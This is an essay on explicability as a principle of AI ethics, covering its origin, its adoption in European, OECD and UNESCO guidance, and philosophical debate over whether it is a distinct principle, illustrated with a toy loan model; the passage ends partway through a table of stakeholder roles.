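# Explicability as a principle for AI: what it demands and the case for formal accounts of models

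## What is explicability and where does it come from?

Explicability is the principle in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) that people should be able to learn how an AI system works and who is responsible for the way it works. A committee led by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed it in *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), arguing that AI needs a fifth principle in addition to the four long used in medical ethics. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) included explicability in its 2019 ethics guidelines. Its two demands, for understanding and for responsibility, now also appear in texts from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

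Most machines do not seem to need a principle of this kind. If a lift stops between floors, an engineer can usually work out why from the design. Many AI systems are different because nobody designed the rule they follow.

### Models, parameters and training

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and outputs numbers. A bank's model might take in facts about an applicant and output 1 for "approve" or 0 for "refuse". Engineers choose the general shape of the function, but nobody writes the rule that the finished model follows. Instead, a training procedure sets the function's parameters, which are numbers inside it that the engineers leave open. The procedure runs the model on examples with known answers, compares each output with the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps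 many times, and for large models the number of repetitions is enormous.

A toy case makes this easier to see. Suppose a lender looks at three yes-or-no facts about an applicant, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- I: the applicant has a steady income
- D: the applicant has low debt
- H: the applicant owns a home

The lender approves when I and (D or H), so an applicant needs a steady income and either low debt or a home, or both. Three of the eight possible kinds of applicant get a loan. The lender refuses someone with a steady income, a lot of debt and no home (I=1, D=0, H=0). Anyone who knows the rule can tell this person that a steady income is required but not enough, and that either low debt or a home would have changed the answer.

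Now suppose the lender never wrote the rule down and instead trains a model on past decisions that happened to follow it. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and approves if the total is 2 or more. The three weights are its parameters, and they all start at 1. Each correction changes the weights of the inputs that were "yes", raising them by 0.25 after a wrong refusal and lowering them by 0.25 after a wrong approval.

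| Stage | Weight of I | Weight of D | Weight of H | Next mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | I=0, D=1, H=1 totals 2: the model approves and should refuse |
| After one correction | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | I=1, D=1, H=0 totals 1.75: the model refuses and should approve |
| After two corrections | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 | None: all eight cases come out right |

Training has worked and every parameter is visible, but the weights can mislead a reader. The rule that the model carries out treats low debt (D) and home ownership (H) as interchangeable, even though low debt has a weight of 1 and home ownership a weight of 0.75, which makes debt look more important. The weights differ only because of the order in which the examples came up. After the first correction, the model also got the indebted homeowner (I=1, D=0, H=1) wrong. If training had reached that applicant first, the two weights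 would have been swapped and the eight decisions would have been the same. Weights of 2, 1 and 1 with a pass mark of 3 also give those decisions.

So even with three parameters, a person can see the numbers without knowing the reason for an output. In this example, a patient person can find the reason by working through all eight cases, but thirty yes-or-no inputs already give more than a billion cases. Large models have billions of parameters, in layers that feed into one another, and nobody has assigned a meaning to any single number. A model is *opaque* when people cannot follow its workings even if they can see all its parameters. Opacity is a separate problem from secrecy. A company that publishes its model's parameters ends the secrecy but may do very little to reduce the opacity.

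Training on past decisions also raises an ethical problem. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* of December 2018 point out that learning algorithms pick up regularities in data, including those that come from biased or incomplete data. If the lender's staff had for years turned down people from one part of town, a model trained on their decisions could well do the same, and no line of code would show the bias.

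### The vocabulary

Explicability combines *intelligibility*, an answer to the question "how does it work?", with *accountability*, an answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?". For the refused applicant, the first answer is the rule about income, debt and homes. The second is the bank that uses the model, whoever picked the training examples, and perhaps a vendor that trained it. Either part can exist without the other, since a bank can accept full responsibility for a model that no one on its staff understands, and there may be nobody responsible for a model that engineers understand perfectly.

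*Interpretability* is the degree to which a given person can understand, from a model's own structure, how it turns inputs into outputs. An engineer may find the three-weight model easy to follow, while the applicant may find it meaningless.

An *intrinsically interpretable model* is one whose own structure serves as its explanation. A short decision tree is the usual example. When the loan rule is written as a tree, the first question is whether the applicant has a steady income. If not, the loan is refused. If so, the next question is whether the applicant has low debt. Low debt leads to approval, and otherwise the last question is whether the applicant owns a home. Our applicant's answers are yes, no and no, and that path through the tree is the explanation for the decision.

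A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Such a method could feed the trained model altered copies of the application, without inspecting its weights, and report that the answer flips when either D or H becomes 1. This report is correct for the toy model, but it is harder to determine whether such reports are reliable for large models.

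"Transparency" and "explainability" are also common in this literature, and authors use them inconsistently. Floridi and colleagues' fourth recommendation calls for a framework to enhance the "explicability" of AI systems, but their fifth refers to it as a framework for "explainability". The AI HLEG's draft tries to settle the terms in a footnote, which defines explicability as covering intelligibility and explainability, and so capturing the need for transparency and accountability. This definition uses four terms where the original had two, and its two main components differ from the original pair. The only safe way to read "transparency" is to check in each text whether it means open code, an understandable model, or a notice that a machine is involved.

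### Six documents and forty-seven principles

Floridi's committee started from the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard textbook. Beneficence is the duty to do good, and non-maleficence is the duty to do no harm. Autonomy is respect for people's own choices, which in medicine means above all the right to accept or decline a treatment. Justice is fair treatment, which in medicine mostly concerns who gets scarce or experimental care.

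By 2018 many organisations had published lists of principles for AI. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) gives the fuller account of the committee's analysis of them. Floridi and Cowls worried about "principle proliferation". If the lists largely agree, they are redundant. If they differ, companies can choose the one they like best. So they compared existing lists to see whether they shared a common set of principles, instead of writing another from scratch.

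Floridi and Cowls chose six documents. Each had to be no more than three years old, deal with AI's effect on society as a whole and not on one industry, and come from a reputable body with members from several sectors and at least national reach. They took 47 principles from the six, after dropping five about the conduct of research from the Asilomar list of 23 and keeping only three of the Partnership on AI's eight tenets, since the others concern the organisation's own aims. Asilomar therefore supplies 18 of the 47, more than a third.

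Most of the 47 principles fitted under the four headings from medical ethics. One demand did not, and the paper found it in all six documents under different names.

| Document | Who produced it | Word for the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Future of Life Institute, with the attendees of a conference | "transparency" |
| Montreal Declaration (2017) | University of Montreal | none quoted |
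| *Ethically Aligned Design*, version 2 (2017) | IEEE, the engineers' association | "transparency" and "accountability" |
| Statement on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems (2018) | European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies | "accountability" in the 2018 paper, "transparency" in the 2019 paper |
| *AI in the UK* (2018) | House of Lords committee | "intelligibility" |
| Tenets (2018) | Partnership on AI, a body of companies, academics and civil society groups | "understandable and interpretable" |

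The table has two small weaknesses. Neither paper gives a word for the Montreal Declaration, although both count it as containing the demand, and the two papers differ on the European Group's word. Sorting 47 principles under five headings takes judgement, and other readers might have sorted some of them differently. The overall finding looks more secure than these details. On the published count, all six documents contain the demand, while only four explicitly state autonomy. Explicability therefore had wider support in this sample than autonomy, one of the four established principles.

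Floridi and colleagues explain why AI needs a principle of explicability that medicine apparently managed without. In medicine, it is normally clear who is the doctor and who is the patient. With AI, whether "we" are prescribing the treatment or receiving it depends on who "we" are, since a small fraction of humanity designs the systems and almost everyone else lives with the results. The systems' workings are also invisible or unintelligible to all but experts, and sometimes to experts as well. Floridi and colleagues conclude that people have to negotiate the terms of this relationship on grounds that ordinary people can understand. Floridi and Cowls specify two audiences for intelligibility: non-experts, such as patients and business customers, and experts, such as product designers and engineers.

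They also caution that all six documents came from either global initiatives or Western liberal democracies, and that the framework would benefit from including regions and cultures the sample leaves out. They single out China, whose government had by then announced its ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030.

A survey like this one is good evidence of what prominent organisations were asking for around 2018, but it cannot settle whether their demand deserves to be a principle. Six committees might agree on a demand that is actually part of justice, say, or just practical advice. The authors give a separate argument for the stronger conclusion.

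### How explicability is supposed to serve the other four

The argument is that nobody can act on the other four principles without explicability. It covers each principle in turn, and readers can substitute the loan model for "AI" throughout.

According to the paper, the first two principles, beneficence and non-maleficence, require that people be able to understand what good or harm AI is actually doing, and in which ways. The lender can count refusals without understanding anything about the model, but the count does not show whether the model refuses people because they could not have repaid or only because they rent. The second case is a real harm, which somebody could correct if they knew how the model uses home ownership.

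In medicine, people mostly lose autonomy against their will, for example through illness, whereas people who use AI give some of it up on purpose by letting a machine decide. They therefore need to keep the higher-level choice about which decisions to hand over, and the power to take them back. Floridi and colleagues call this "meta-autonomy" and compare it to a pilot's ability to switch off the autopilot. To make that choice, people need to know how the AI would act in their place. A loan officer who hands applications over to a model without knowing that it will refuse every applicant with irregular income has hardly decided to delegate those refusals.

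The other half of the principle, accountability, comes from justice. If something goes seriously wrong, somebody must answer for it, and the paper argues that working out who requires knowing why it went wrong. Suppose the refused applicant had very little debt. A credit agency may have supplied a false record, the vendor may have trained the model badly, or the bank may have set the pass mark too high. Each explanation makes a different party responsible, but the refusal looks the same. Accountability therefore depends on intelligibility, which is probably the paper's best reason for putting the two under one name.

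The 2018 paper calls for "some understanding" of why the bad outcome arose. A year later, Floridi and Cowls call for "adequate understanding", and only where the outcome is serious. Neither paper explains how to tell whether an understanding is adequate. The argument also justifies explicability by its usefulness to the other four principles, and philosophers dispute whether something useful in this way is a principle at all.

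The committee also had practical purposes. Floridi and colleagues warn of a "black box" mentality, the habit of treating AI systems as beyond human understanding and therefore beyond human control. Their examples are deaths caused by self-driving vehicles and more routine matters, such as automated decisions about parole and creditworthiness. Their 20 recommendations to policymakers include a framework under which individuals could get a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" of how a system reached a socially significant decision, especially when the consequences are unwelcome. They expect different industries to need different versions of this framework. They also recommend procedures that let courts scrutinise algorithmic decisions. To decide who is responsible, they suggest starting from a maxim of Roman law, that whoever draws the advantage from a situation should also bear its inconvenience.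 For the loan model, that would initially be the bank.

### From the proposal into policy

The principle reached European policy quickly. The Commission set up the AI HLEG in June 2018 with 52 members. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes the process in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Its members came from universities, industry, consumer organisations and trade unions, and its rules of procedure required them to adopt texts by consensus where possible. They published a draft on 18 December 2018, received comments from more than 500 people and organisations, and issued the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019.

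In its draft, the group adopted all five principles and credited Floridi's committee for them. It gave explicability the motto "Operate transparently" and divided it in a new way, into technological and business model transparency. Technological transparency meant systems that people can audit and that people with different levels of expertise can understand. Business model transparency meant telling people what a system's developers and operators intend with it. The group also called explicability a precondition for informed consent, which ties it back to medical ethics more closely than the original paper had.

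The final guidelines have four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. The group derived seven more concrete requirements from these four principles. Beneficence, one of the four older principles that explicability was meant to assist, is no longer on the list of principles, although "societal and environmental wellbeing" is among the requirements.

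The group kept explicability but qualified it. It wants open processes, openness about what a system can do and what it is for, and decisions that can be explained, as far as possible, to the people they affect. It concedes that people can't always explain why a model produced a particular output, or which combination of inputs led to it. For these "black box" cases, the group's guidelines call for other measures instead: traceability (keeping records of the data and steps behind a decision), auditability, and clear communication about the system's capabilities. The group says that how much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be.

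This is a sizeable concession. Records and audits do a lot for accountability because they help establish who did what, but they do much less for intelligibility. An auditor could have the complete training history of the three-weight loan model and still not notice that debt and home ownership are interchangeable. So for the most opaque models, the guidelines accept a version of explicability that consists mostly of accountability. The seven requirements also separate intelligibility from accountability. One requirement is transparency, which Smuha lists as comprising traceability, explainability and communication. Another is accountability, which covers audits, the reporting of harms, and redress.

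The guidelines are voluntary, and the duties that bind companies come from legislation. Floridi and Cowls disclose that Floridi chaired the committee that proposed explicability and was also a member of the AI HLEG. They write that the guidelines largely adopted the framework and then influenced the OECD's principles. That influence is impressive, but it means the later texts cannot count as independent confirmation of what the six earlier documents had suggested.

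The OECD does not use the word "explicability". The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which its member governments last revised in May 2024, has five principles. The third is "transparency and explainability" and the fifth is accountability, so the two halves stand apart here too. Under the third, those who develop and operate AI systems should provide meaningful information for four purposes:

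- to give people a general understanding of AI systems, including their limitations
- to make people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, including at work
- to let those affected understand an output, through plain information about the data, factors, processes or logic behind it
- to let those whom a system has harmed or disadvantaged challenge its output

Only the third item carries the condition "where feasible and useful". Read literally, this means that the refused applicant should always receive enough to contest the decision, but should receive the reasons behind it only where giving them is feasible and useful. It is hard to see how the applicant could make much of a challenge without the reasons. The 2024 revision also expanded the text on traceability and risk management and moved it under accountability. The OECD (2024) then counted 47 adherents, including the European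 Union.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has the widest reach of these texts, since all 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. "Transparency and explainability" is the seventh of its ten principles, and "responsibility and accountability" is the eighth.

Governments from every region have now signed up to both demands, so despite the worry about a Western sample, it is hard to argue that only Europeans and North Americans care about understanding AI systems or holding someone responsible for them. The claim that they belong in a single principle has been much less widely accepted. The AI HLEG adopted the combined principle but then assigned its halves to separate requirements, and neither the OECD nor UNESCO combined the two demands.

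## Should explicability be a principle of its own?

Nearly everyone in this debate sees some value in understanding AI systems. They disagree about whether explicability is as basic a principle as the four from medical ethics, or only something people need in order to follow those four. They also disagree about whether an ethical demand for explanations should apply to AI at all. These two questions are easy to confuse, but an answer to one doesn't settle the other. Someone could deny that explicability is a principle and still think hospitals should be forbidden to use opaque models.

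### A fifth principle or part of the other four?

The difference matters most when a model is opaque but seems to cause no other problem. Suppose a city uses an opaque model to time its traffic lights. Journeys get shorter, no district loses out and drivers remain as free as before. The opacity still counts against the model if explicability is a basic principle, but if explicability only serves the other four principles, it is hard to say what the objection would be.

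Making explicability a separate principle also risks counting the same consideration twice. A doctor might have to choose between an accurate but opaque model and a less accurate one that she can explain to her patients. The principle of autonomy already covers their ability to give informed consent. If she also weighs explicability separately, she may count informed consent twice against accuracy.

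The most detailed case for keeping four principles comes from radiology. In *Explicability of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2021) examined why radiologists' professional bodies ask for explicable AI. They searched the medical research database PubMed and narrowed 97 results to seven white papers and statements from 2018 to 2020. All seven cite the opacity of AI systems, but their other reasons vary and include doctors' need to catch errors, justify a diagnosis or keep patients' trust. The French radiologists are especially strict, holding that a doctor who can't explain an algorithm's result to the patient must not use it, even as a second opinion.

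Ursin and colleagues then argue that the existing four principles already cover these reasons, so a fifth is unnecessary. Doctors need to catch a system's mistakes because they have duties to avoid harm and do good. Patients need to understand how doctors assessed them in order to consent, which falls under autonomy. Justice entitles patients to the same chance as others to clear up their doubts, and to a justification when somebody denies them care they could reasonably expect.

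Adding a principle also has a drawback. Other specialties have already expanded their lists, to seven principles in public health, ten in global health nursing and 16 for AI in nuclear medicine. Ursin and colleagues worry that each addition dilutes the rest and makes it harder to see how they interact. Floridi and Cowls had also complained of "principle proliferation", so their own concern applies to explicability, the fifth principle they proposed.

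The seven documents are a small sample from one specialty, but the argument does not depend heavily on them. Its test for what counts as a principle is weaker. For Ursin and colleagues, explicability may not need to be a separate principle if at least one of the four covers what it requires. Non-maleficence might also fail that test, since avoiding harm could be part of doing good. Ursin and colleagues also define explicability more narrowly than Floridi does, mainly as the duty to make sure that people understand the information they get, which leaves out much of accountability. They do see some use in the word, because it reminds doctors that communicating takes more effort than disclosing.

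Other critics reject explicability as a separate principle for AI in general. They define a principle as a general norm for guiding and judging conduct that points to something worth pursuing for its own sake. Avoiding harm and treating people fairly both qualify. They argue that explicability is an "epistemic requirement", meaning something people need in order to know whether they are following a principle. Their clearest example is fairness. Even the most minimal idea of justice requires a lender to treat like cases alike, and the critics hold that nobody can check this without some explanation of the model.

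That last step is slightly too strong. The lender could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the part of town, and count how often the decisions differ. This would reveal at least some unequal treatment without making the model any less opaque. But this correction strengthens the critics' case, because it makes explicability one of several means to fairness, and a means that people can sometimes do without is a poor candidate for a basic principle.

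Floridi himself seems to have accepted part of this. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019), a review of 425 sources on putting AI ethics into practice, describes explicability as a "second order principle", different in kind from the other four and important because of its links to all of them. When Morley and colleagues turn the principles into practical requirements, they also put audits and redress under justice, which moves much of the accountability half of explicability there. Traceability, explainability and interpretability stay under explicability.

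The review by Morley and colleagues gives a practical reason to care about the list of principles, regardless of the philosophical question. Developers who wanted to make a system explicable had the most tools to choose from at the testing stage, and most of these were statistical methods for explaining outputs after training. Morley and colleagues suspect that explicability attracts this work partly because it looks like a problem that mathematics can solve. They warn that a community that favours one principle this way loses the flexibility to put another first. National security, for example, might require putting the avoidance of harm first.

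Defenders of the fifth principle can accept that explicability serves the other four and still call it a principle. Beauchamp and Childress originally presented their four as "mid-level" principles, which people who disagree about moral theory could all accept and doctors could apply to cases. On this view, a principle is justified if it helps connect moral theory to concrete decisions, even if it doesn't name an ultimate good. Explicability seems to qualify, because under most moral theories it would be wrong for a professional to rely on a tool she knew she could not understand, and the demand for explicable models gives developers and doctors fairly practical guidance. Bioethics also has something of a precedent in a proposed principle of "mutuality", which is likewise about the other four and requires people facing a conflict between principles to look for a way to advance all the values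 at stake.

This is a good answer to the objection that a principle cannot serve other principles, but the standard may be too permissive. Informed consent also mediates between theory and practice, yet it is normally treated as an application of respect for autonomy, not as a principle of its own. The best available reason to treat explicability differently is probably its breadth. Consent belongs mainly to autonomy, while Herzog (2022) argues in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine* that explicable algorithms strengthen autonomy, beneficence and fairness.

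Much of this dispute is about classification, since both sides want doctors to understand their tools and both rank explicability below the other four principles. "Second-order" seems the better description, because neither side gives a convincing case in which opacity is wrong even though it endangers none of the four. This classification does not reduce the explanations that hospitals owe. Ursin and colleagues reject explicability as a fifth principle, but still conclude that doctors must not use opaque systems unless these provide "a certain degree of explicability". They base this partly on their reading of European data protection law, and leave the required degree to further research.

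### Should the demand fall on decisions instead of AI?

The philosopher Scott Robbins makes a more radical objection in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019). He takes the purpose of explicability to be "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. He uses it to mean that a person can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an algorithm's decision. He argues, on three grounds, that a principle of explicable AI is the wrong way to get such control.

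Robbins argues that the need for an explanation comes from the harmful act, not from whoever did it. When his daughter hits her brother, he expects her to explain herself, but when she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why, nobody minds. It would be silly to conclude that children must be explicable. In the same way, a refused loan calls for reasons whether a model or a bank clerk refused it. When a model flags a suspicious card payment, however, Robbins thinks no explanation is needed. The bank locks the card until the customer confirms the payment, and people only care how well the model performs. Many versions of the principle do apply only to decisions that significantly affect people, but Robbins thinks this qualification makes the principle a rule about decisions rather than about AI.

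He is right that whether people owe an explanation should depend on the stakes, and this is now a common way to frame the problem. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, also find opacity especially serious in sensitive contexts such as criminal justice, health care, finance and the allocation of scarce resources. But Floridi and colleagues had already limited their recommendation to "socially significant" decisions, so his correction applies more to careless versions of the principle than to theirs.

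Moreover, requiring explanations for decisions soon means requiring something of the systems that make them. A bank can ask a clerk to explain a refusal afterwards, but it can't ask an opaque model, so before buying a model it has to establish whether the model's refusals can be explained. Robbins himself concludes that nobody should use opaque machine learning for decisions that require an explanation, which is a rule about which systems may be used for which decisions.

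His second argument is that a general principle would deprive society of useful low-risk systems. Nobody needs an explanation for a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. A harder example is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Robbins reports that it recognised cardiac arrest with 93% accuracy, against 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster on average. In his view it cannot cause harm, because a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without the software.

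That is true only if operators listen as carefully as before. Robbins concedes in a footnote that they may come to assume that there is no cardiac arrest unless the software detects one. This tendency to favour a machine's suggestion is called "automation bias" in one of the radiology statements in the study by Ursin and colleagues. Robbins also considers a mole-classifying model low-risk, since a "malignant" result simply leads to a biopsy. He says little about the opposite error, in which the model classifies a melanoma as harmless and the patient goes home. Both systems may still be well worth using, and the accuracy figures for emergency calls are a strong argument for the cardiac arrest software. But the setting is high-risk, so somebody has to test how people behave around these systems before calling them safe.

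### The catch

Robbins's third argument, which gives his paper its title, is that explicable AI would be unnecessary. An explanation gives someone control over a decision only if that person can judge whether the considerations the model used were acceptable. So somebody must already know which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that programmers could then write those considerations into ordinary software, and nobody would need machine learning.

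Robbins gives the example of a model that refuses someone a loan and explains that the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. A reviewer will reject that decision, but will accept one explained by a low ratio of debt to savings and a high ratio of income to rent. Since the reviewer evidently already knew that debt and income were relevant and height was not, Robbins would have the bank program a rule about debt and income.

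The difficulty is that a list of acceptable considerations is not yet a rule. The toy lender from the previous section shows how much is missing. Suppose the lender knows that steady income (I), low debt (D) and home ownership (H) are the only admissible facts. There are eight kinds of applicant and therefore 256 possible rules for approving or refusing them. Suppose the lender also knows that every fact should matter in at least some cases, and that a "yes" should never count against anyone. Nine rules remain:

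- one requires all three facts
- one requires any two of them
- one requires any single fact
- three require one particular fact together with at least one of the others, like the lender's actual rule, I and (D or H)
- three accept either one particular fact alone or the other two together

All nine rules use the same considerations, and a reviewer could find each of them acceptable. Yet the strictest approves one of the eight kinds of applicant, and the most generous approves seven. The lender needs repayment records to find out which rule best separates people who repay from people who don't, and the purpose of training is to learn from such records. Real models take in amounts instead of yes-or-no answers, so there are unlimited possible rules.

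Robbins could reply that the lender should use machine learning to discover the rule and then write it down. He recommends something similar for unexpected findings. If a diagnostic model relied on a particular eye colour, researchers could test whether the colour indicates the disease and, if it does, add it to conventional software. But then machine learning would not be redundant, because it would have found something the experts did not know. The lender could also use machine learning to train a short decision tree on the records, and a person could check every consideration in the tree before it was used. Robbins sets such intrinsically interpretable models aside to concentrate on opaque ones, so the catch does not apply to them.

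A reviewer can recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones. Most people would object if a bank refused someone credit because of their height, even if they couldn't say how the bank should assess credit. An explanation can therefore let a reviewer veto a decision even if she could never have written the rule behind it. But a reviewer who had never heard of a link between eye colour and the disease could not tell whether eye colour was a good reason. And where there is no agreed standard, as in Robbins's example of the brushstrokes in a modern painting, an explanation may be interesting but cannot justify anything.

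In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) grants some facts that count against the catch. He notes that reasonable hiring committees disagree about how much weight each consideration should have. He also says that the point of machine learning is to detect patterns people cannot put into words, such as those that identify handwritten numbers. If so, knowing which considerations are acceptable isn't enough to write the software.

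Robbins's conclusion is still negative, but he now argues for it differently. He compares post-hoc explanations to translations from a language that nobody can read. If people can't state the model's pattern themselves, they can't tell whether the translation is any good. When an output can be checked, as when a biopsy shows whether a mole is cancerous, an explanation might still give researchers something to investigate. When it can't, as with the claim that someone is the best candidate for a job, people would need to assess the considerations behind it, and Robbins thinks a post-hoc explanation only adds one opaque process to another. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues instead that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify decisions they make with AI. The disagreement is now about whether people can trust the explanations,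 which is a better question than whether they would have any use for them.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

Some medical ethicists object that medicine has never required explanations of this kind. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for many decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. It was enough that trials and experience showed the drugs helped.

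Trusting plausible explanations has even harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this plausible theory was false. These critics conclude that hospitals should test a model on the exact task it will perform, compare it with the alternatives and forbid other uses. A general preference for simpler models, which some critics have called a "lethal prejudice", would lead to more deaths if the simpler models missed more disease.

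In a well-known case from pneumonia care, a model learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The records were accurate, but these patients had survived because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Defenders of testing reply that the model correctly predicted who dies under standard care, and that the hospital would be misusing it to decide who can safely do without treatment. They are right, but a test on more records from the same hospital would have confirmed the model's predictions. The hospital could have discovered the problem only by inspecting what the model had learned or by running a trial of the actual decision with patients at risk, and inspection was cheaper and safer.

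Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer the charge of lethal prejudice on practical grounds. They argue that designers should take into account that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. An accurate model saves nobody if doctors ignore it, but this argument depends on doctors' attitudes, which could change.

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, bases a reply of principle on the difference between relying on something and trusting it. People rely on a machine to work, and are disappointed if it doesn't. Trust also involves a moral expectation, so a person who trusts someone can be betrayed. A trustworthy party has to be competent and to respond to the interests of whoever is counting on it. A pill can't respond to anyone, but the people and institutions that develop and test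 it can, so Cheon accepts that patients may reasonably trust an unexplained pill. Decisions in which due process matters, such as lending, are different. People expect a lender to be fair as well as accurate, and Cheon argues that nobody can establish fairness while the grounds of the decision stay hidden.

This argument works better for loans than for diagnosis. A loan applicant has grounds for complaint if the bank refused her for a bad reason, even if she would have defaulted. A patient with a correctly diagnosed melanoma has much less to complain about if the model relied on a feature that no dermatologist could name. The comparison with drugs is therefore a strong argument against requiring explanations everywhere in medicine, but a weak one against requiring them in lending or criminal sentencing.

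### A duty that other values can outweigh

Cheon proposes treating explicability as a *prima facie* duty, which holds unless a weightier consideration overrides it. The four principles of medical ethics already work like this. For example, a doctor has a duty to respect a patient's choices and to prevent harm, and when the two conflict she has to weigh them. Cheon observes that Floridi and colleagues never made clear whether their fifth principle was an absolute requirement, a recommendation or something in between.

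The duty applies only to morally significant uses. Cheon concentrates on systems that assess people's capacities, characters or other properties in ways that affect their lives, as in sentencing, job interviews and predictive policing. Spam filters and Go programs fall outside it. Developers bear the duty most directly because they build the models, but so do the organisations that order them and the regulators that supervise them. Within its scope, the duty can give way to four other values:

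| Competing value | Cheon's example | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A complex model diagnoses disease better than one that people can follow | Somebody has to measure the gain for each task |
| Speed | Emergency response cannot wait for a detailed explanation | The explanation can often come afterwards |
| Privacy | A full explanation of a hiring decision reveals sensitive facts about an applicant | A shorter explanation may avoid the problem |
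| Fairness | A simple model relies on a stand-in for race or gender | An opaque model may use the same stand-in without anyone noticing |

The conflict with accuracy is the most serious of these, and writers disagree about how general it is. Ursin and colleagues say that more explicable systems are generally less accurate. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, more cautiously say that an interpretable model may be less accurate in some instances. They would rather face that loss openly than rely on post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold". The toy lender would lose no accuracy, because the short decision tree and the three-weight model give the same answer in all eight cases. A company that invokes accuracy to excuse an opaque model should therefore have to show that it built an interpretable model and that the interpretable model was less accurate.

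Cheon leaves open how to settle conflicts between principles in general, but adds that any trade-off is legitimate only if the people it affects accept it. That condition is hard to meet. Someone who urgently needs a loan will probably agree to almost any terms of assessment, and applicants rarely get a say in which model the bank buys.

The proposal also shows that it matters little whether explicability is a basic principle. Cheon treats autonomy and trustworthiness as more fundamental and explicability as instrumental to them, but he still counts explicability as a duty. Anyone who weighs it against accuracy should then ask how much autonomy and justified trust are at stake in the case, without counting explicability again as a separate good.

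### What each position would permit

The table applies these positions to the toy lender and to a model that checks moles for cancer. Some entries extend an argument beyond the field it was written for.

| Position | Loan model | Diagnostic model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicability is a fifth principle | The bank should use a model it can explain, such as the short tree | The hospital should do the same, and opacity counts against even an accurate model |
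| Four principles are enough (Ursin and colleagues) | Justice entitles the refused applicant to reasons, so the bank must be able to give them | Doctors may use it only if they can explain to some degree how it reached its result |
| Decisions need explanations, AI as such does not (Robbins) | The bank should write the rule itself and not use opaque machine learning | Doctors may use an opaque model that classifies moles better than they do |
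| Tested accuracy is enough in medicine | The argument does not directly cover lending, where fairness matters as well as prediction | Doctors may use an opaque model for the exact task on which it has proved itself |
| Explicability is a *prima facie* duty (Cheon) | The bank needs an explicable model unless it has a good reason that those affected accept | Doctors may use an opaque model if the gain in accuracy is important enough |

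For the loan, every position that gives a direct answer implies much the same conclusion. The bank should give the refused applicant reasons, and it has no excuse for withholding them, since the short tree provides them without any loss of accuracy.

These positions lead to different conclusions about diagnosis. Suppose an opaque model finds 95 of every 100 melanomas and an interpretable one finds 90. Robbins would allow the opaque model, and so would the ethicists who put accuracy first, provided that it had passed tests on the patients it will be used for. Cheon could allow it too, because missing five more cancers in every 100 is a weighty reason against the interpretable model. Ursin and colleagues would still want the doctor to be able to explain the result. If the interpretable model also found 95, the hospital would no longer have a reason to override Cheon's duty and would have to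 switch to that model. Robbins would still let the hospital use either one.

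## What must be explained, to whom, and how well?

A bank that tells a refused applicant "our system assessed your application" has given her some explanation. To judge whether the bank has met its duty, we must first settle what it has to explain, to whom, and how well.

### A decision, a model and a process

People who ask for an explanation may want to understand a single decision, the model as a whole, or the process by which an organisation built and used the model. Researchers usually call an explanation of one decision *local* and an explanation of the whole model *global*. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) note in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* that a global explanation can be anything from the source code and training data to a short overview like the one Google publishes of its search engine. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance by the UK's data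 protection regulator (the ICO) and its national institute for data science (The Alan Turing Institute), treats the process as a separate category. According to the legal news service Out-Law, the guidance distinguishes between explanations of how people govern a system throughout its design and use and explanations of what happened in a particular case.

The toy lender can give all three. The local explanation of the refusal (I=1, D=0, H=0) is that either low debt or a home would have changed the decision. The global explanation is the rule, I and (D or H). The explanation of the process includes the fact that the lender trained the model on its staff's past decisions.

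None of these can replace another. Of the nine plausible rules in the previous section, four would refuse this applicant but approve her if she had either low debt or a home. The lender's actual rule approves nobody without a steady income, but the rule that requires any two of the three facts approves a homeowner with low debt and no steady income. So the applicant could have an accurate explanation of her refusal and still not know whether a steady income was essential. And someone who knew the complete rule could not tell whether the model imitates the staff's past decisions or predicts who repays, since training on records of either decisions or repayments might have produced that rule.

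### Five roles

Cheon distinguishes five roles that people play around a system of this kind. The table applies them to the lender.

| Role | In the loan case | What they need to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The vendor's engineers | Where the model goes wrong, and enough of its workings to explain it to others |
| Algorithm-user | The loan officer | What lies behind a recommendation, and when to reject it |
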